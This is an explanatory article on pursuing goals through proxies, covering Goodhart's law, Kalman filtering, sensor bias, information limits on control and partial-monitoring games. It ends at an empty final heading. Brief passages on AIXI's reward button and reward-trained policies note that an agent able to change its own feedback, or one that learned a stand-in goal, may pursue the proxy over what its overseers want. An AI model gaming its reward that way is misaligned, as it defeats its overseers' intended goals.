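# Pursuing a goal that can be observed only through proxies

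## What it means to pursue a goal one cannot observe

Many agents have to bring about a state of the world that they cannot observe directly. A household thermostat is about the simplest example. It has to hold a room at a set temperature, such as 20 degrees, but its only input is the bend of a strip made of two metals. One metal expands more than the other, so the strip curls as it warms and straightens as it cools, and at a certain point it closes an electrical contact that turns on the boiler. A doctor who wants a patient to live longer but sees only blood tests is in a similar position, though blood tests are a much less reliable guide to survival than the strip is to temperature. Control theory, decision theory, medicine and machine learning all address when such an agent can still succeed, and their answers depend heavily on what the agent knows about how the signal relates to its goal.

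The room's temperature is the *target*, the feature of the world that the thermostat exists to bring about. The bend of the strip is a *proxy*, an observable quantity that stands in for the target because the two usually move together. *Feedback* is whatever the agent observes after acting. For the thermostat it consists of later bends of the strip, but feedback can include more than the proxy. The householder also hears complaints from whoever sits by the window, and those may be a better guide to the temperature than the strip is. An *observation model* is an account of how observations depend on the state one cannot observe. The thermostat has no such model of its own, but its manufacturer had one and built it into the dial by matching each amount of bend to a temperature. In a cold draught the strip still bends as physics requires, but the calibration is wrong. If the dial shows 20 and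 the room is at 23, the three-degree difference is the *proxy error*.

### Expected utility over unseen states

Decision theory has a standard rule for acting under uncertainty, and the rule turns out not to need a visible target. Write $o$ for everything the agent has observed, $a$ for an action, $s$ for the state of the world that results, and $U(s)$ for the utility of that state, a number expressing how good it is. The agent should choose

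$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_s P(s \mid o, a)\, U(s).$$

For each action, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible resulting state by the state's probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. Because $U$ is a function of states, observations affect the choice only through the probabilities. These come from Bayes' rule, by which $P(h \mid o)$ is proportional to $P(o \mid h)\,P(h)$, where $h$ is the present hidden state, $P(h)$ is the prior (what the agent believed beforehand) and $P(o \mid h)$ is the observation model.

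Suppose the room is equally likely to be cold or warm, and the strip reads "cold" 90% of the time in a cold room and 20% of the time in a warm one. After a "cold" reading, the probability that the room is cold is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. Let utility be 1 if the room ends up comfortable and 0 otherwise, and suppose that heating makes a cold room comfortable and a warm one uncomfortable. Then heating has an expected utility of 0.82 and doing nothing has 0.18, so the agent heats. An agent that heats only after a "cold" reading ends up with a comfortable room 85% of the time, though it never observes the temperature or the comfort. It would achieve 50% without the strip and 100% if it could observe the temperature.

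Some formal agents can observe what they maximise. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which chooses actions to maximise the expected sum of rewards $r_k + \dots + r_m$. It considers every computable environment that fits its history and gives each program $q$ a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length, so simpler environments count for more. AIXI receives its rewards as inputs, alongside its observations. If its programmers press a reward button whenever they like what it has done, reward is AIXI's target but only a proxy for what the programmers want. The difference between utility over states and utility over inputs becomes serious once an agent can change its own feedback.

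### Whether pursuit requires access

A sceptic could deny that the agent in the example is pursuing the temperature. The objection comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training software in which a numerical reward adjusts the program's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions. In the standard set-up, the reward goes to the training procedure and never to the policy. The sceptic concludes that the policy cannot be pursuing reward, because nothing can pursue what it has no direct access to. At best, the policy contains some stand-in that matched the reward during training. For example, software might be trained with a reward for reaching the exit door in mazes where the exit doors happen to be red. In a maze with a blue door and red objects lying about, it might head for either the door or the red objects, because both habits would have earned the same reward in training.

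The maze shows that a policy's goal can differ from the reward that shaped it, but the general principle is a much stronger claim, and the formula above is a counterexample to it. "Access" to a thing can mean perceiving it or having a representation of it, and expected utility requires only a representation, plus evidence that bears on the thing. People often pursue goals they cannot observe. Someone who writes a will is trying to affect events she will never observe, and it would be odd to say she is really pursuing the feeling of having signed it.

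The objection is partly right, because the agent does need a representation of its target, and the formula takes $U$ as given without explaining how the agent acquired it. Software that has learned from reward alone never received a utility function over states, so the reply does not show that such software pursues what its trainers wanted.

Even with $U$ in place, the reply assumes that the agent has a prior that gives some weight to the way the world really is, a condition called realizability. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that is part of its environment is smaller than that environment, so it cannot hold an accurate, detailed model of the whole. The true world is then not among the agent's hypotheses, and several of the usual guarantees for Bayesian reasoning no longer hold. They add that the Bayesian calculation is very often intractable.

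The observation model matters at least as much. If the strip hangs in a draught so cold that it reads "cold" whatever the room's temperature, an agent that still uses the old model will take each reading as evidence of 4.5 to 1 that the room is cold. After five readings, if it treats them as independent, its odds will be more than 1,800 to 1. More data makes this agent more confident but no more accurate. An agent that knew about the draught would stay at 50% however long it watched, because cold and warm rooms now produce the same readings. The temperature is then not *identifiable* from the strip, meaning that no number of these readings could determine it. Knowing about the draught prevents false confidence but doesn't help the agent heat the room.

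The last assumption is that $U$ is defined, which is slightly tricky even for a thermostat. The air near the ceiling may be several degrees warmer than the air at the floor, so somebody has to decide which of them "the room's temperature" refers to. The difficulty is far larger with targets like health or learning. Demski and Garrabrant include the "ontological crisis" among their open problems, in which an agent discovers that the terms of its goal do not match the world.

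### Proxies under pressure

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that using a proxy tends to disturb its link to the target, which the discussion so far has treated as fixed. They consider this an inherent risk in any goal-oriented system. They call the pursuer of the goal a "regulator". It uses a proxy to reward or select "agents", which may be employees, embryos or patterns of activity in a brain. They say regulators can rarely do without a proxy because many goals are not directly observable, nobody can foresee every consequence of an action, and choosing consistently between options requires a single scale on which to rank them.

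John and colleagues give two conditions that create pressure for a proxy to diverge from its goal. The proxy must have consequences for the agents, so that something drives it up, and the system must be complex enough to contain many causal routes to the proxy that are partly independent of the goal. When both hold, a search for easy ways to raise the proxy will eventually find some that do nothing for the goal. The argument rests mainly on the second condition, and they concede that their hypothesis about it still needs rigorous testing. The hypothesis is that greater causal complexity makes the best action for the proxy less likely to be the best for the goal. They also say that pressure does not guarantee failure. Some signals are so tightly linked causally to the goal that they cannot be faked, and the risk of bankruptcy limits how far a firm's internal metrics can drift from profit.

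One of the paper's biological examples is the opossum. Some marsupials bear more young than they have teats, and the newborns must crawl to the pouch and latch on or die. The paper cites an observation from 1920 of 18 newborn Virginia opossums competing for 13 teats. It interprets speed to the teat as the mother's proxy for the quality of her offspring, and argues that the young have evolved exceptionally strong forearms in response, so that a weaker infant with good forearms can beat a healthier one that grew evenly. It is a neat case, in which nobody intends to cheat. But the interpretation is the paper's own, and the count of newborns doesn't show that weaker infants beat healthier ones.

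George Ainslie raises a different worry about the article's treatment of addiction. John and colleagues treat dopamine signals as the brain's proxy for the organism's fitness or wellbeing, and addictive drugs as a way of raising the proxy alone. In his commentary, *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, Ainslie (2024) replies that natural selection is too slow to set a living person's goals. Reward has to set them, and it inevitably drifts away from what is adaptive. Birth control, for example, improves people's welfare but reduces the number of their offspring. He says addictions and sensible choices run on the same reward process and differ only in the time course of their rewards. This resembles the direct-access argument in that the real goal is what reaches the agent, and the supposed goal behind it is a historical explanation of why that thing is rewarding.

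I think the objection holds against only part of the thesis. As John and colleagues say, whether a proxy has failed depends on which goal one ascribes to the system. That goal is open to dispute for a brain, which has several candidates, but much less so for a regulator with a stated goal.

### Four Goodhart effects

The wider literature treats such cases as instances of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In the paper's model, a regulator cannot act on the true goal $G(s)$, so it admits only states whose measured value $M(s)$ reaches some threshold $c$.

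In the *regressional* effect, selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise in the proxy, so the goal falls short of the score. If the proxy is the sum of the goal and independent noise, both standard normal, a state that scores 4 has an expected goal value of 2. In the *extremal* effect, selection pushes the system into unusual states where the relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, if a wind gauge reads low above its design limit, the relation between its reading and the damage changes at the speeds that matter most.

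The *causal* effect occurs when the regulator intervenes to raise the proxy, but the intervention does not affect the target or breaks the link between the two. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone who carries an umbrella to make it rain. The *adversarial* effect occurs when other agents exploit the regulator's reliance on the proxy for their own goals. John and colleagues describe Hanoi in 1902, where French officials fighting plague paid first for dead rats and then one cent for each rat's tail. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, and some residents began to breed rats for the bounty.

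These effects often occur together. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that as optimisation pressure (how strongly the agent selects for a high proxy score) rises, regressional effects tend to appear first, then causal, extremal and adversarial ones. If that is roughly right, a proxy that works well under low pressure has been tested only for regressional effects, the mildest of the four.

### Three meanings of success

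"Success" can mean reaching the optimum, doing better than before, or avoiding harm, and an agent can succeed in one of these senses while failing in another.

Whether an agent's performance is optimal depends on what it is compared with. The thermostat agent's 85% is the best any agent could do with that strip, but an agent that sees the temperature could reach 100%. Learning theorists usually measure *regret*, which is how far an agent falls short of the best fixed choice or policy, as measured on the target. Low regret is an achievement, but an agent can have it and still do badly if every policy in the comparison is bad.

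Doing better than before is a much weaker demand than having the goal rise in step with the proxy, and a poor proxy often meets it. A basketball team chosen purely for height will probably beat a team drawn at random, even though skill does not rise in step with height. Suppose the proxy is $M = G + \xi$, where the error $\xi$ is independent of the goal $G$, and we select the states whose proxy value clears some threshold. Whatever the distribution of the error, a state with a higher $G$ is at least as likely to be selected as a state with a lower one, so the average $G$ among the selected states is at least the overall average.

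More selection is not always better, however. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the same sum $M = G + \xi$ and distinguishes a weak form of the law from a strong one. With normally distributed errors, only a very weak form appears. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than huge successes, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. Pushing the proxy higher in that region lowers the goal's value. This report calls that *proxy failure*, though John and colleagues use the phrase for any divergence between proxy and goal. With independent errors, even an agent in that region does no worse on average than one that picks at random.

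Harm, meaning that the target ends up lower than it started, requires something more, such as an error that grows as the target falls or an action that damages the target directly. The second happened in Hanoi. When the officials ended the bounty, the breeders released their now worthless rats, and the city's rat population surged.

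## Steering a hidden state with noisy sensors

Control theory includes the most favourable version of the problem. The agent cannot observe its target, but it knows exactly how its readings depend on the target, and nobody is trying to exploit those readings. Engineers can work out the best possible policy and calculate in advance the fixed amount by which noise in the proxy worsens performance. A sensor that always reads too high by some unknown amount is more dangerous, and whether the agent can correct for it depends on how the target behaves.

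### The linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem

Suppose a boat has to stay on the centre line of a wide channel. Let $x$ be its distance to the right of the line in metres, with negative values to the left. Every minute the wind shifts the boat by a random amount $w$, and the helmsman shifts it by an amount $u$ of his choosing, so its next position is

$$x' = x + u + w.$$

In fog he cannot see the line and has only an instrument that reads $y = x + v$, where $v$ is random error. Both $w$ and $v$ are normally distributed around zero and independent from minute to minute. The variance (average squared deviation) is 1 for $w$ and 2 for $v$. The target is an $x$ close to 0, the proxy is $y$, and the proxy error is $v$.

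This is a small case of the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, or LQG. In the general version, as the lecture slides in Stanford's *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control with Partial State Observation* (2009) set it out, the state is a list of numbers that evolves by $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t$, and the readings are $y_t = Cx_t + v_t$. The agent knows the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ and the size of the noise. It chooses each $u_t$ from the readings so far to minimise

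$$J = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\left(x_t^T Q x_t + u_t^T R u_t\right) + x_N^T Q x_N\right],$$

where $Q$ sets the penalty for being away from zero and $R$ the penalty for effort. For the boat, $A$, $B$, $C$ and $Q$ are all 1. Effort is free, so $R$ is 0. (The slides require a positive $R$, but in this one-dimensional case the solution survives without it.)

A helmsman who could see $x$ would choose $u = -x$. The next position would then be $w$, with a variance of 1, which is the lowest possible because the wind acts after he does. If a helmsman who can't see $x$ also ignores the instrument, the variance grows by 1 every minute.

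### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter combines the readings into a running estimate of the state. *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* (Kalman, 1960) presented it in recursive form, so each new estimate needs only the previous estimate, its variance and the latest reading. Navigation became one of its main uses.

The filter begins each cycle with a prediction, made by adding the known push $u$ to the last estimate. The wind adds uncertainty, so if the estimate had variance $\Sigma$, the prediction has variance $S = \Sigma + 1$.

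Then comes a correction. The filter compares the new reading with the predicted position $\hat{x}^-$ and moves part of the way towards it:

$$\hat{x} = \hat{x}^- + L\,(y - \hat{x}^-), \qquad L = \frac{S}{S+2}.$$

The gain $L$ is the fraction of the discrepancy that, on average, comes from the boat's position rather than from the instrument. The correction reduces the variance to $(1-L)S = 2S/(S+2)$.

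If the helmsman starts out very unsure of his position, with a variance of 10, the first gain is 0.83, because almost any reading is better than his guess. The next two gains are 0.57 and 0.52, and they then settle at 0.5. By then the variance before each reading, $S$, has stopped changing, so putting the corrected variance back into the prediction step gives $S = 2S/(S+2) + 1$, or $S^2 - S - 2 = 0$. The positive solution is $S = 2$, and the variance after each reading is 1. None of this depends on the values of the readings, so the helmsman could calculate every gain before leaving harbour.

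Suppose the filter predicts that the boat is on the line and the instrument reads 3 metres. The estimate is 1.5 metres, so the helmsman pushes the boat 1.5 metres to the left. Its next position is $x - \hat{x} + w$, which has a variance of 2, with 1 from the estimate's error and 1 from the wind. A helmsman who treats the reading as the true position pushes the boat 3 metres to the left. Its next position is then $w - v$, which has a variance of 3 because his push includes the instrument's full error.

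| Policy | Push | Long-run variance of $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| See the position | $u = -x$ | 1 |
| Use the Kalman filter | $u = -\hat{x}$ | 2 |
| Treat the reading as the position | $u = -y$ | 3 |
| Ignore the instrument | $u = 0$ | grows without limit |

In this example, each push returns the predicted position to zero, so the filter's next estimate is half the next reading, and the best policy is $u = -y/2$. The helmsman who takes readings at face value pushes twice as hard in response to the same reading.

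The face-value helmsman does worse because he forgets that a high reading is partly luck, which is the regressional Goodhart effect. The proxy is a poor estimate of the boat's position, but in this problem it is a perfectly good objective. The instrument's error is fresh each minute and independent of the position, so the average squared reading always equals the average squared position plus 2. A helmsman who cared only about keeping future readings small would therefore also choose $u = -y/2$.

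### Acting as if the estimate were true

The best policy in any LQG problem is $u_t = K_t \hat{x}_t$, where $\hat{x}_t$ is the agent's estimate of the state and $K_t$ is the gain it would use if it could see the state. The agent acts as if its estimate were true. Engineers call this the *separation principle*. The Stanford slides show that $K_t$ does not depend on the sensor or the noise, and that the gain of the filter that produces the estimate does not depend on the costs, so the filter and the controller can be designed separately.

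Uncertainty gives the agent no reason to act more cautiously, or to spend effort on finding out where it is. Caution doesn't help because the cost is squared. The expected value of $x^2$ is $\hat{x}^2 + \Sigma$, and $\Sigma$ does not depend on the agent's actions, so uncertainty adds the same amount to the expected cost of every action and doesn't change which action has the lowest. Experimenting doesn't help either, because the agent knows its own push and can subtract its effect, so no push makes the next estimate any better.

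The proof works backwards from the final step. At each stage, the lowest achievable future cost has the form $\hat{x}_t^T P_t \hat{x}_t + q_t$, where $q_t$ contains the terms due to noise and uncertainty, which no action can change. The total cost is therefore the cost when the state is known exactly plus the extra cost of not knowing it. For the boat, each is 1 per minute.

Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, found that early proofs often assumed without checking that $\Sigma$ is independent of the actions. If an agent applies a nonlinear rule to its readings, the resulting motion is no longer Gaussian, and a proof has to show that the agent cannot extract extra information from the data. They point to a popular textbook by Kwakernaak and Sivan that proved the principle for linear rules but claimed it in general "without qualification".

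The difficulty arises only in continuous time, where actions and readings affect each other without delay. The boat example is a standard discrete-time problem, so the difficulty doesn't affect it. Georgiou and Lindquist resolve the continuous case by requiring the feedback equations to have a unique solution for every path the noise could take. Their result also covers some noise with sudden jumps, if the agent uses the true conditional mean instead of the Kalman estimate.

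A weaker separation between estimation and control holds much more widely. In *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025), the agent estimates the whole probability distribution over states given everything observed, then bases its action on that distribution. This is essentially the expected-utility rule for unseen states again. Whether it works depends mainly on the information pattern, meaning which data the agent has when it decides.

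Acting as if a single best guess were true is reliable only with the special features of LQG. Suppose there are rocks two metres to the right of the centre line and nothing else matters. The helmsman's best guess is that he is on the line, with a standard deviation of one metre. If he acted as if the guess were true, he would stay put, but he should steer left because he might be far enough to the right to hit the rocks.

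### A sensor with a constant bias

The Kalman filter assumes that sensor errors are white noise, with no connection between one moment's error and the next. As Zanetti and Bishop (2017), in *Kalman Filters with Uncompensated Biases*, note, real sensors often have a persistent error as well, such as a constant bias. The boat's instrument then reads

$$y = x + b + v,$$

where $b$ is fixed and unknown.

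Suppose $b = 3$ and the helmsman, not suspecting a bias, keeps using $u = -y/2$. The boat drifts until the readings average zero, which happens three metres to the left of the line. Its average squared distance from the line rises from 2 to 11, but the readings still have an average of 0 and a variance of 4, just as they would with an unbiased instrument. Keeping the readings small is now a different goal from keeping the boat on the line, and better steering would only keep the boat closer to the wrong position.

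The standard remedy is to treat the bias as part of the state, so that the filter estimates the pair $(x, b)$. This can succeed only if the readings contain enough information to determine both. Caltech's textbook chapter *Output Feedback* explains that a system is *observable* if its state can be recovered from its inputs and outputs. A linear system with $n$ state variables is observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking $C, CA, \dots, CA^{n-1}$ has rank $n$, meaning that its rows give $n$ independent equations for the $n$ unknowns.

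For the boat with a biased instrument, $C = (1 \;\; 1)$, because the reading is the sum of position and bias. Both persist from minute to minute, so $A$ is the identity matrix and the stack is

$$\begin{pmatrix} C \\ CA \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its rank is 1, so the test fails. A boat one metre further right with a bias one metre smaller would always produce the same readings. Steering doesn't help, because a known push moves both candidate positions equally. The bias $b$ is therefore not identifiable in the sense of the previous section, and the helmsman's initial beliefs will always affect his estimate of it. If he started with independent variances of 4 for the position and 4 for the bias, even an endless series of readings would leave him with a variance of at least 2 for the bias.

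Now tie the boat to an elastic mooring that pulls it a tenth of the way back to the centre line each minute, so that $x' = 0.9x + u + w$. The instrument and its bias stay the same, but the stack becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} C \\ CA \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank 2. The data now determine $b$ in the long run. The mooring gives the boat a resting place that does not depend on the instrument. If the helmsman leaves the boat alone, its position averages zero, so the readings average $b$. If he steers, he can subtract the effect of his pushes and reach the same answer. The free boat had no such reference point, because its equation of motion is the same wherever one puts the zero.

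The rank test gives only a yes or a no, but the amount of data required varies continuously, so a system can pass the test and still need more data than it can collect in any period that matters. With the mooring, the average of $n$ readings estimates the bias $b$ with a variance of about $102/n$ when $n$ is large. The helmsman needs around a hundred readings to know $b$ to within a metre (one standard deviation), and about ten thousand to know it to within ten centimetres. If the mooring pulled the boat back by only 1% a minute, he would need a hundred times as many readings for the same precision.

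Steering without allowing for sensor bias can also be worse than not steering, depending on the system. Left alone, the moored boat has an average squared distance from the line of about 5.3. Steering with a Kalman filter that is tuned to the mooring but doesn't account for a bias of 3 holds the boat around 2.4 metres to the left and raises that average to about 7.6. On the free boat, the same mistake gives an average squared distance of 11, but the biased instrument is still worth using because the boat would wander without limit if left alone.

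Control does not always require full observability. Lecture notes from KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, define a weaker condition, *detectability*, under which any part of the state that the readings cannot reveal must die away by itself, which in discrete time means shrinking at every step. Suppose the moored boat's instrument has a bias that also shrinks by a tenth each minute. Because position and bias then shrink at the same rate, the readings can no longer separate them, but the ambiguity shrinks too and soon stops mattering. The free boat with a constant bias does not meet even this weaker condition.

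The same notes give a version of the separation principle that doesn't require Gaussian noise or a quadratic cost. If a linear system is detectable and the controls can stabilise it, then combining any stable estimator with any stabilising feedback rule gives a stable system, though it may be far from optimal.

Another sensor sometimes solves the problem. *Observability conditions for biased linear time invariant systems* (Bembenek, Chmielewski and Kalata, 1998) studies how additional measurements change the conditions for estimating biases. For the free boat, a second instrument is enough if it has no bias, however noisy it is. If it has its own unknown bias, neither bias can be determined, because comparing the two instruments reveals only the difference between their biases. Agreement between several proxies is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right, unless there is reason to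 trust at least one.

Practitioners do not always run the test. Bauer (2025), in *Sensor Bias Ambiguity in GNSS–IMU Pose Estimation and Its Solution*, complains that work on navigation with satellite signals and inertial sensors usually omits a rigorous check of observability, and uses observability calculations to argue that the suspicion of invalid assumptions is justified. In such problems the agent's own movement can matter. While a vehicle travels in a straight line, its accelerometer's bias looks just like an error in its estimated tilt, and suitable manoeuvres can separate the two. An action then has value as an experiment, so the clean division between estimating and acting no longer holds. (Learning theorists use a condition also called observability for repeated games in which the agent never sees its losses.)

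### How much control information can buy

The boat's instrument is useful because it carries information about the boat's position, and we can ask how much control a given amount of information allows. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits by *entropy*, $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin with two heads has none. The *mutual information* $I(X;C)$ is how much knowing $C$ reduces the entropy of $X$ on average.

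In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit in these terms. They compared *open-loop* control, in which the controller acts without looking at the system, with *closed-loop* control, in which its action depends on an observation. If $X$ is the system's state before the action and $C$ is the state of the controller, then

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} + I(X;C).$$

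The left side is the reduction in the state's entropy with feedback, and the first term on the right is the largest reduction possible without feedback. Each bit of information can therefore remove at most one more bit of uncertainty from the system.

Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gives a short proof. An observation narrows the distribution of the state, which lowers its entropy by $I(X;C)$ on average. The controller then applies a fixed action to the narrowed distribution, as a blind controller would, so the action removes at most $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$. Pooling the results over all possible observations cannot lower the entropy further, so the total reduction is at most $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} + I(X;C)$.

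Their simplest example is a system with two states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can either leave the state alone or flip it. If the states are equally likely, a blind controller achieves nothing. With a perfect sensor, it can flip every 1 to 0, using one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy. With a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, it receives 0.53 bits and removes 0.53 bits. But if the state has a 90% chance of being 0 to begin with, the same sensor supplies 0.21 bits and the controller can't use them to remove any entropy. After a reading of 1, the two states are equally likely, so flipping is no better than waiting. The bound limits how much entropy a controller can remove with the information it receives, but doesn't guarantee that the information will be useful.

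The same accounting applies to the free boat with an unbiased instrument. When the boat's position has a variance of 2, each reading carries half a bit of information about it. The filter's push reduces the variance from 2 to 1 before the next gust of wind, which lowers the entropy by half a bit and so meets the bound exactly. The wind then adds half a bit back. A helmsman who starts from the same position and uses $u = -y$ gets the same half bit but achieves no reduction, because his push replaces the position's variance of 2 with the instrument's variance of 2. Touchette and Lloyd derive the general result that, with Gaussian noise, responding to the full reading falls short of the bound, while scaling the response by the ratio of the state's variance to the reading's variance attains it. For the boat, that ratio is the Kalman gain of 0.5.

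The bound also gives the minimum information needed to control systems that magnify small errors. Touchette and Lloyd simulated about ten thousand trajectories of the logistic map, $x_{n+1} = r x_n(1 - x_n)$, which is chaotic for some values of $r$. Near one of their target points, each step stretches small differences by a factor of about 1.5, which adds 0.59 bits of entropy. A controller must gather at least that much information per step just to hold the state there. Their controller came close to this limit with a sensor that reported which cell of a fine grid the state was in, but did clearly worse with Gaussian sensor noise.

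Low entropy is necessary for control, as Touchette and Lloyd say, but it isn't sufficient. A boat held firmly three metres off the line has the same entropy as one held equally firmly on it. The bound limits how tightly an agent can confine the state but doesn't address whether the state is in the right place. Later work has partly filled that gap. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis to more general convex cost functions.

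### A password and a million-bit message

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, asked a question that sounds almost identical. If an agent observes some additional bits about its environment, can it perform more than that many additional bits of optimisation? He conjectured that it cannot.

His definition of optimisation begins with a randomly chosen goal $G$. The agent knows the goal, may also see an observation $O$, and takes an action that affects an outcome $Y$. The number of bits of optimisation is the largest achievable value of $I(G;Y)$, where $I(G;Y)$ measures how much an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome alone. An agent that can reliably bring about whichever of eight outcomes its goal requires performs three bits of optimisation. The conjecture was that seeing $O$ raises this number by at most the entropy of $O$.

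In simple cases, one bit of observation gives one bit of optimisation. For example, if the outcome is 0 when the action matches a hidden random bit and 1 otherwise, an agent that cannot see the bit has no influence over the outcome, but one that can see it chooses the outcome freely.

Wentworth then refuted the conjecture himself, building on attempts by Yair Halberstadt. The counterexample is a channel that can carry a million-bit message but is locked with a random 50-bit password. The agent submits a message and a guess at the password. If the guess is right, the message goes through; otherwise, the output is all zeros. An agent that doesn't know the password has a 1 in $2^{50}$ chance of guessing it, so it can expect to transmit about a billionth of a bit. If it first observes the 50 bits of the password, it can transmit all million bits, so 50 bits of observation add about a million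 bits of optimisation.

This does not contradict Touchette and Lloyd, whose entropy reduction measures how predictable the outcome becomes under a given policy. Wentworth's quantity measures how many different outcomes the agent can choose between as its goal varies. If the agent wants to send one particular message, the output is almost certainly all zeros without the password and certainly that message with it. The output has almost no entropy in either case, so by Touchette and Lloyd's measure the password achieves almost nothing. The password is valuable because it lets the agent choose among $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible messages.

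The lock can be changed so that entropy does fall. Suppose the right password erases a memory of a million random bits. An agent that has seen the password removes a million bits of entropy after gathering only fifty, while a blind agent removes almost none. The bound still holds because its open-loop term is a maximum over all possible starting distributions, as Touchette and Lloyd make explicit in the longer paper. In one of those distributions, the password is always the one the blind agent tries. The blind agent then also erases a million bits, so the right side of the bound is at least a million and fifty, which is far too loose to be informative here.

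One reader objected that the fifty bits leave out most of what the agent must know, since a password is useless to someone who doesn't understand the lock. That is true, and Wentworth's set-up, like LQG, assumes the agent already knows the mechanism. But the example still shows that a proxy can't be judged by the number of bits it carries. A few bits about the right variable can give the agent a great deal of control, while the free boat's biased instrument supplies half a bit every minute without ever revealing where the centre line is.

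## Repeated choices in which the loss is never shown

The helmsman knew how his boat moved and how large the noise was. *Partial monitoring*, a framework from learning theory, requires neither kind of knowledge. An agent faces the same choice many times, and the outcomes may follow no statistical law. After each choice the agent sees a signal, but the signal need not show how good the choice was.

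A spam filter labels each email "spam" or "not spam". A wrong label incurs a loss of 1 and a right one incurs no loss, but the filter isn't shown which labels were wrong. It can also ask the user about an email, for a fixed loss of $c$, and it then receives the correct label. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) describes this game with two matrices, which the table below combines.

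| Action | Loss if spam | Loss if not spam | Symbol if spam | Symbol if not spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label "spam" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Label "not spam" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ask the user | $c$ | $c$ | 1 | 2 |

The losses form the loss matrix $L$, and the symbols form the feedback matrix $\Phi$. In each of $n$ rounds, the learner picks an action $a$, while an opponent or chance determines the outcome $i$. The learner then sees the symbol $\Phi_{ai}$. It incurs the loss $L_{ai}$ but sees neither the loss nor the outcome, though the symbol may reveal the outcome.

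The learner knows both matrices before the first round, which is a great deal to know. $L$ specifies the target completely, and $\Phi$ is a perfect observation model, so the outcomes are the only unknown. If the filter asks about 100 emails and 70 turn out to be spam, it can work out that labelling all of them "spam" would have cost 30, even if it has never used that label. If it didn't know which symbol meant spam, the same answers would support either label equally well. (Feedback whose meaning is unknown is a separate problem.)

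An opponent could make every action costly, so regret here compares the learner with the best fixed action in hindsight:

$$R_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} L_{a_t i_t} - \min_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{n} L_{a i_t}.$$

Learning theorists measure a game's difficulty by its *minimax regret*, the expected regret of the best possible learner against the worst possible outcomes. If minimax regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $n$, that learner's average loss per round approaches that of the best fixed action.

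### The price of a question

Without the option of asking, the filter receives the same symbol whatever happens, so it must behave identically whether all $n$ emails are spam or none are. If it labels $m$ emails as spam on average, its expected regret is $n - m$ in the first case and $m$ in the second. One of these is at least $n/2$, so no learner can guarantee expected regret that grows more slowly than $n$.

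Suppose the filter can also request the correct label, with a loss of 1, the same as for a wrong label. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) uses this version, known as label-efficient prediction. Requesting the label is never the best action, since choosing between the two labels by coin flip gives an average loss of only 0.5, but it is the only way to learn anything.

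If the emails arrive at random, a simple plan is to ask about the first $m$ and then use whichever label looks better. The questions add regret proportional to $m$. The answers give the proportion of spam to within about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so choosing the wrong label afterwards adds at most around $1/\sqrt{m}$ per email, or $n/\sqrt{m}$ in total. The sum $m + n/\sqrt{m}$ is smallest when $m$ is around $n^{2/3}$, and the regret is then also of order $n^{2/3}$. For a million emails, that means roughly 10,000 questions. When the outcomes follow no pattern, the learner has to spread its questions at random through the whole run, but the regret grows at the same rate.

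No plan improves on this rate. Lattimore and Szepesvári's proof for games of this type compares two worlds that can be told apart only by taking an action that adds loss. In the spam game, the proportion of spam could be $1/2 + \Delta$ in one world and $1/2 - \Delta$ in the other. Telling them apart takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ questions. A filter that asks far fewer will often use the wrong label in at least one of the worlds, which adds a loss of order $\Delta n$. If $\Delta$ is about $n^{-1/3}$, the loss from asking and the loss from mistakes are both on the order of $n^{2/3}$, so the filter cannot avoid a loss of that size.

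Reducing the loss from asking changes the rate as well as the total loss. With $c = 0.3$, asking is the best action whenever between 30% and 70% of the emails are spam. When the two labels are nearly tied, asking has the lowest expected loss, so the filter gets the information at no extra loss. The close decisions are now between asking and one of the labels, near 30% or 70% spam, where asking has barely more expected loss than the label it replaces.

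Bartók, Zolghadr and Szepesvári (2012), in *An adaptive algorithm for finite stochastic partial monitoring*, explain why such games have a lower rate. If two actions differ by $\delta$ in average loss, the learner needs about $1/\delta^2$ tries to tell which is better. Each try of the worse one adds $\delta$ to the extra loss, for a total of about $1/\delta$. The total also cannot exceed $\delta n$, and the smaller of $1/\delta$ and $\delta n$ is never more than $\sqrt{n}$. For a million emails, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000.

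### Recovering a difference in losses

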